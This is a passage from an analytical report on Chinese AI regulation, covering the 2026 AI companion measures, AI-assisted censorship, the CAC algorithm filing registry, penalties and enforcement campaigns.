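The same mixture of aims appears in the measures on AI companions that the CAC and four other bodies issued on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July and add to the earlier rules without replacing them, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools that involve no such interaction.

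Article 8 begins with familiar political bans, including one on promoting "historical nihilism", the Party's term for challenges to its version of history. It also forbids providers from pandering to users to the point of emotional dependence, or manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. An adult who chats for two hours without a break must get a reminder of the time. If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

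These duties regulate a relationship, which goes beyond removing or ranking content. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) see regulators shifting their focus from content compliance to AI's effects on psychology and social relations, and note that the CAC has also drafted rules for digital virtual humans. People's Daily Online's *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026) describes another draft, which would keep minors away from virtual intimate relationships and addictive online services.

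Roeingh (2026) reports in *Love, Simulated* that Alibaba's Qianwen closed its companion service on the day the measures took effect, and that Tencent's Yuanbao closed its own two weeks earlier. ByteDance's Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to a sister app. Observers have linked the policy to China's falling birth rate, since officials may fear that virtual partners will replace real ones.

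The measures do not ban companions for adults, and Article 6 encourages companionship services for older people (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, 2026). Closing a whole service therefore resembles the over-compliance that Lucero found among platforms in 2019, and Roeingh says the meaning of "sustained emotional interaction" remains vague. But Roeingh does not report the companies' reasons, and the cost of safety assessments and age checks could explain the closures equally well.

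The closures also show that the companion rules placed real burdens on major AI companies for reasons that had little to do with political speech. This complicates the view of Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese technology regulation, who argued in 2024 on the European Chinese Law Research Hub that China combines strict control of information with lenient, growth-minded regulation of the AI industry.

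### Censorship with AI

Both sets of provisions require companies to build systems that recognise unwanted content, and AI has made those systems more capable. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, writes that WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan text, images and video in real time, which lets them suppress material before it spreads instead of deleting it later. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and long life. A WeChat user then reported that a private joke about "immortality" never reached a colleague.

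Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, also says such systems are limited because people who expect censorship avoid sensitive subjects or use puns and coded language, which leaves the software fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Studies that simulated adding posts from foreign platforms found that these did not fill the gap, partly because political language inside China differs so much from language abroad. Platforms therefore still need human reviewers for ambiguous cases. Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions allows providers to use "technical measures or manual methods" to review what users enter and what the system produces.

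## Can the regulator enforce the rules?

The CAC can make companies remove content, label synthetic media and file descriptions of their algorithms. There is much less evidence that it can check how a recommendation algorithm works. The fines in the Recommendation Provisions are small, so the CAC relies mainly on the registry, orders to correct, enforcement campaigns and the threat of suspending a service.

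### Who must file

A service must file if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". An older CAC rule on security assessments lists forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) as examples. The rule also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can move people to take part in a particular activity. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao advise companies to read the test broadly, since any service that provides information to the public might meet it.

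The duty to file applies to providers of recommendation services, deep synthesis services and generative AI, and to firms that supply deep synthesis technology. A firm that licenses a voice-cloning model to someone else's app may therefore have to file even if it has no users of its own.

### How filing works

Under the final rules, as translated by DigiChina, a company must file online within ten working days of starting to provide a recommendation service. The filing includes the company's name, the form of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the company proposes to publish. A Guangzhou government filing guide also lists a signed commitment and a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security.

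The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display in its app or on its website. If the filed details change, the company has ten working days to update them.

Under Article 25, officials issue a filing number if the documents are complete. The article does not authorize them to refuse a complete filing on the ground that the algorithm is harmful. Separate articles on safety require providers to carry out a security assessment, and let regulators conduct their own and set a deadline for corrections.

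Chinese lawyers disagree about what kind of legal act filing is. Liu Tianlong (2025) argues in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that this dispute has hampered the filing system. Liu also criticises the unclear limits on what companies must submit and the lack of a proper mechanism for making filings public.

### What the public sees and what the CAC sees

The CAC published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page with six short answers. One covered Weibo's "hot search" list of trending topics. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, report Weibo's description, which amounts to this formula:

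popularity = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

A reader learns what Weibo counts, but not how it measures each kind of popularity or sets the coefficient. Sheehan and Du say that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could essentially have guessed the formula.

The CAC gets more information than this. Sheehan and Du studied screenshots in the registry's user manual and found that providers must name each open-source or self-built dataset used to train the model and give its source. They must also state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. Other sections are titled "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual does not show what information those sections require.

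Companies upload the self-assessment as a PDF, which the public cannot read. Sheehan and Du say it could be anything from cursory to comprehensive. They think it may cover control of public expression, because the rules emphasize this and some registered algorithms exist to find and remove illegal content. It may also cover misuse of generative models or attacks meant to fool an algorithm. Sheehan and Du conclude that the registry apparently does not give the government direct access to companies' code, although some observers had assumed it did.

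They compare the filings with model cards, the short documents that some AI developers publish about their models. A model card typically shows how well a model performs for different demographic groups, so outsiders can look for bias. In China's registry, the government makes that judgement and also decides what counts as a security risk.

### The limits of explaining a recommendation

A personalised video feed is much harder to describe than Weibo's four-term formula, because no short list of reasons explains why a particular clip came next.

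When the CAC released its draft in 2021, Toner expected users' right to an explanation to be hard to enforce because techniques for explaining algorithms were still immature. European lawyers had already argued for years, without agreement, about whether EU data protection law gives people a similar right. Giving users more data does not solve the problem. When TikTok, Douyin's international counterpart, let users download everything it held on them, they got a spreadsheet with thousands of rows of video IDs and watch times.

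Article 16 is less demanding. It requires a company to publicise the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms of its algorithm, and something like Weibo's formula would probably be enough. Users could then know in general how a service ranks content but not why they saw a particular item.

Sheehan and Du suggest that the CAC may lack the in-house expertise to understand what companies submit. They cite a report of a meeting where ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simple language to explain their work to CAC officials. One meeting, held in 2022 or earlier, is weak evidence of the CAC's expertise today.

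The government knew it needed specialists. In September 2021 the CAC and eight other bodies gave themselves about three years to build a full system for governing algorithms, according to DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). Their plan included daily monitoring, a filing system and specialised teams to analyse how algorithms work and where they fail. Searches turn up no public account of how large those teams became or what they found.

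### How the registry has grown

The rules on generative AI reuse the registry, as the Deep Synthesis Provisions do. The Carnegie Endowment noted this about the 2023 draft. But the timing is stricter for generative AI. A recommendation service can file after it launches, while a generative AI service that can shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before it launches. Zhang calls this a licensing requirement in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

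The Guangzhou guide distinguishes algorithm filing from two newer procedures for generative AI. A company launching a generative AI service files its model through the provincial office, which forwards the application to the national CAC. A company whose product runs on a model that has already completed filing only has to register with the local office.

Both lists have grown fast. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the CAC's announcement of 20 November. The newest filings included three services that run on phones and one that offers human-like interaction. In December the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, put the number of filed services at more than 1,300 and their combined registered users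 at over five billion in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026). China has about 1.1 billion internet users, so the user figure must count many people several times.

The CAC publishes deep synthesis filings in batches. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* records 487 algorithms in the August 2024 batch. Searches found no current total for deep synthesis or recommendation algorithms, so only the generative AI figures show how filings have grown to date.

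The number of filings can rise without closer supervision. *AI Governance in China* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rapid growth in filings to an industrial policy that favours AI development by leading domestic companies. If so, the totals partly reflect the size of the industry.

### Fines and suspensions

The 2021 draft of the recommendation rules set a maximum fine of 30,000 yuan, then about $4,600. Creemers explained that a 1996 law stopped ministries from setting higher fines for business offences in their own rules. The limit had stayed the same while internet companies grew to billions in turnover. The legislature had just revised the law on administrative penalties, and Creemers expected fines to rise.

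The fines did rise modestly. That November the State Council raised the usual ceiling for ministry rules to 100,000 yuan, and the final Recommendation Provisions set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Under Article 31, regulators first issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the problem. They impose a fine only if the company refuses or the case is serious, and they must then also suspend "information updates" for a time. For a large platform, the suspension is a much greater threat than the fine, because a news or video app that cannot add new material soon loses its audience. Companies that obtain a filing number with false documents face the same range of fines and lose the number.

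These penalties cover duties such as filing, letting users turn recommendations off and avoiding addictive design. Article 32 leaves many other breaches to "relevant laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules", without naming any. These breaches include failing to promote mainstream values, remove unlawful content, protect delivery workers or charge customers fairly. A platform therefore can't tell from the provisions alone what penalty it risks by promoting too little approved content.

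Some of those other laws are much harsher. The Personal Information Protection Law, which also bans unreasonable price differences in automated decisions, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover for serious violations. In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from 1 January 2026. The amendment raised the maximum fine for a platform that fails to stop the spread of illegal content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases, where regulators can also close the app or revoke the company's licence.

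So a company can face a fine a hundred times larger for leaving illegal content online than for never filing its algorithm. The amended law also mentions AI for the first time, in a new article that supports research and calls for ethical standards and risk monitoring. The article contains no specific duties for companies that run recommendation algorithms.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws. If a service poses a large information security risk, regulators can require it to suspend information updates, new account registration or other functions.

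### Special actions

The CAC does much of its enforcement through special actions, time-limited campaigns in which it orders checks and corrections across an industry. It began one on algorithms on 8 April 2022, five weeks after the Recommendation Provisions took effect. The order (DigiChina, *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action*, 2022) required local offices to have companies inspect their own algorithms, file them and appoint staff responsible for algorithm security. Joint teams would visit some companies, and those with problems would get a deadline to fix them.

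The campaign was due to run until early December. The first 30 filings appeared partway through, so the campaign may have helped start the registry. The CAC does not seem to have published how many companies it inspected or punished.

In November 2024 the CAC and three other agencies started another campaign on algorithms, which ran until February 2025. They told platforms to deal with feeds that trap people in narrow interests, manipulated trending lists, delivery times that put workers at risk, and price discrimination. The 2022 rules already covered most of these subjects. Zhuang says platforms have since added a "one-click" function for breaking out of narrow feeds, but he gives no usage figures.

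Many more figures are available for campaigns against content. Zhuang counts over 60 special actions between 2021 and 2025, in which the authorities removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts. Cowhig (2026) translates Zhuang's article in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* and introduces it as a matter of China's "ideological security".

A 2026 campaign targeted AI misuse, including false information, impersonation and content harmful to minors. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), authorities had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps by September. A July bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree gives figures of more than 14,000 AI products and over six million items for the first phase, so the two tallies probably cover different periods.

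Xinhua also reports that Douyin, Weibo and other platforms expanded their databases for detecting altered faces and cloned voices, and that phone makers rechecked apps already in their stores. Beijing's local office had platforms upgrade their review systems, while Shanghai's pressed them to carry out internal audits. All of this information comes from the CAC, and none of it shows how much banned material stayed online.

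In April 2026 the CAC found that the video editor CapCut (Jianying in Chinese), the app Cat Box and the website Instant Dream AI had not properly labelled synthetic content. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) reports that local officials summoned the operators, warned them and ordered corrections. All three are ByteDance products, so regulators were checking one of China's largest technology companies within eight months of the labelling measures taking effect. ByteDance had failed to comply with a fairly clear rule despite its ample resources.

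### Lenient enforcement and informal pressure

Wang and colleagues find that China "rarely punishes digital platforms" and say enforcement focuses on regulating AI operators instead of protecting users. They recommend giving local regulators more power and encouraging the industry to regulate itself.

Zhang explains that the government might choose to be lenient because it invests in the AI companies it regulates, supplies them with data and buys their products. American limits on chip exports and a weak economy gave it further reasons not to burden the industry. Zhang argues that China's 2023 rules on generative AI do little to protect the public and mainly signal to companies and investors that the government supports growth. The danger is that regulation will lag behind the technology until a serious accident happens.

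This leniency does not extend to information control. By February 2023, authorities had told Tencent and the financial technology company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Apple later removed more than a hundred similar apps from its Chinese store on official orders. Neither step required a fine. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply after a phone call or a meeting with officials, and that compliance would not show up in a count of formal penalties.

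Informal pressure works best on things officials can easily see, such as whether an app is in a store or a video has a label. It is harder for them to tell whether a feed encourages addiction, and a company could promise to fix it without changing much. Zhang's argument also rests mainly on the generative AI rules and local laws, and she made it before the higher fines of 2026. It therefore applies less directly to recommendation algorithms today.

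### Evidence for and against institutional decay

In 2019, Lucero predicted institutional decay, in which agencies lose the ability to share information and divide up tasks. He has not discussed the registry or these penalties, so any link between them and his prediction is an inference.

The registry is evidence against the prediction about gathering information. Sheehan and Du write that officials previously "didn't know what they didn't know" about algorithms. The filings gave them an outline of the important ones and a basis for requesting more information. Officials then reused the procedure for deep synthesis and generative AI, which suggests they were building on experience. Sheehan and Du liken this to the government's early attempts to control social media, which looked clumsy but gradually became effective.

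Responsibilities are also clearer than they were among the 15 bodies Lucero examined in 2019, because the Recommendation Provisions put the CAC in charge of overall coordination. Cooperation is still a problem, however. Zhuang writes that the most prominent problems often involve several departments, and calls for better information sharing and joint enforcement. Chinese officials routinely call for more coordination, so this supports Lucero's concern only weakly. Zhuang also says that violations have become harder to detect, trace, prove and punish.

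The poor quality of the information is the strongest point in Lucero's favour. Companies describe and assess their own algorithms, and the CAC may not be able to check what they write. Campaign results mostly count removals, which can rise because enforcement improves or because there is more to remove. This resembles the reporting Lucero criticised in 2019, when officials measured AI policy by how much activity it produced. But Zhuang also admits in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, that some platforms still put traffic before responsibility and that algorithms still encourage addiction, more than four years after the rules banned them from doing so. Officials in a badly decayed system would have little reason to report such failures publicly.

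Penalties are rare, which is equally consistent with a weak regulator, a regulator whose warnings companies obey, or a government that wants its AI industry to grow. Independent tests of whether platforms' algorithms match their filings would help distinguish these explanations, especially if researchers repeated the tests over several years to see whether the match got worse.
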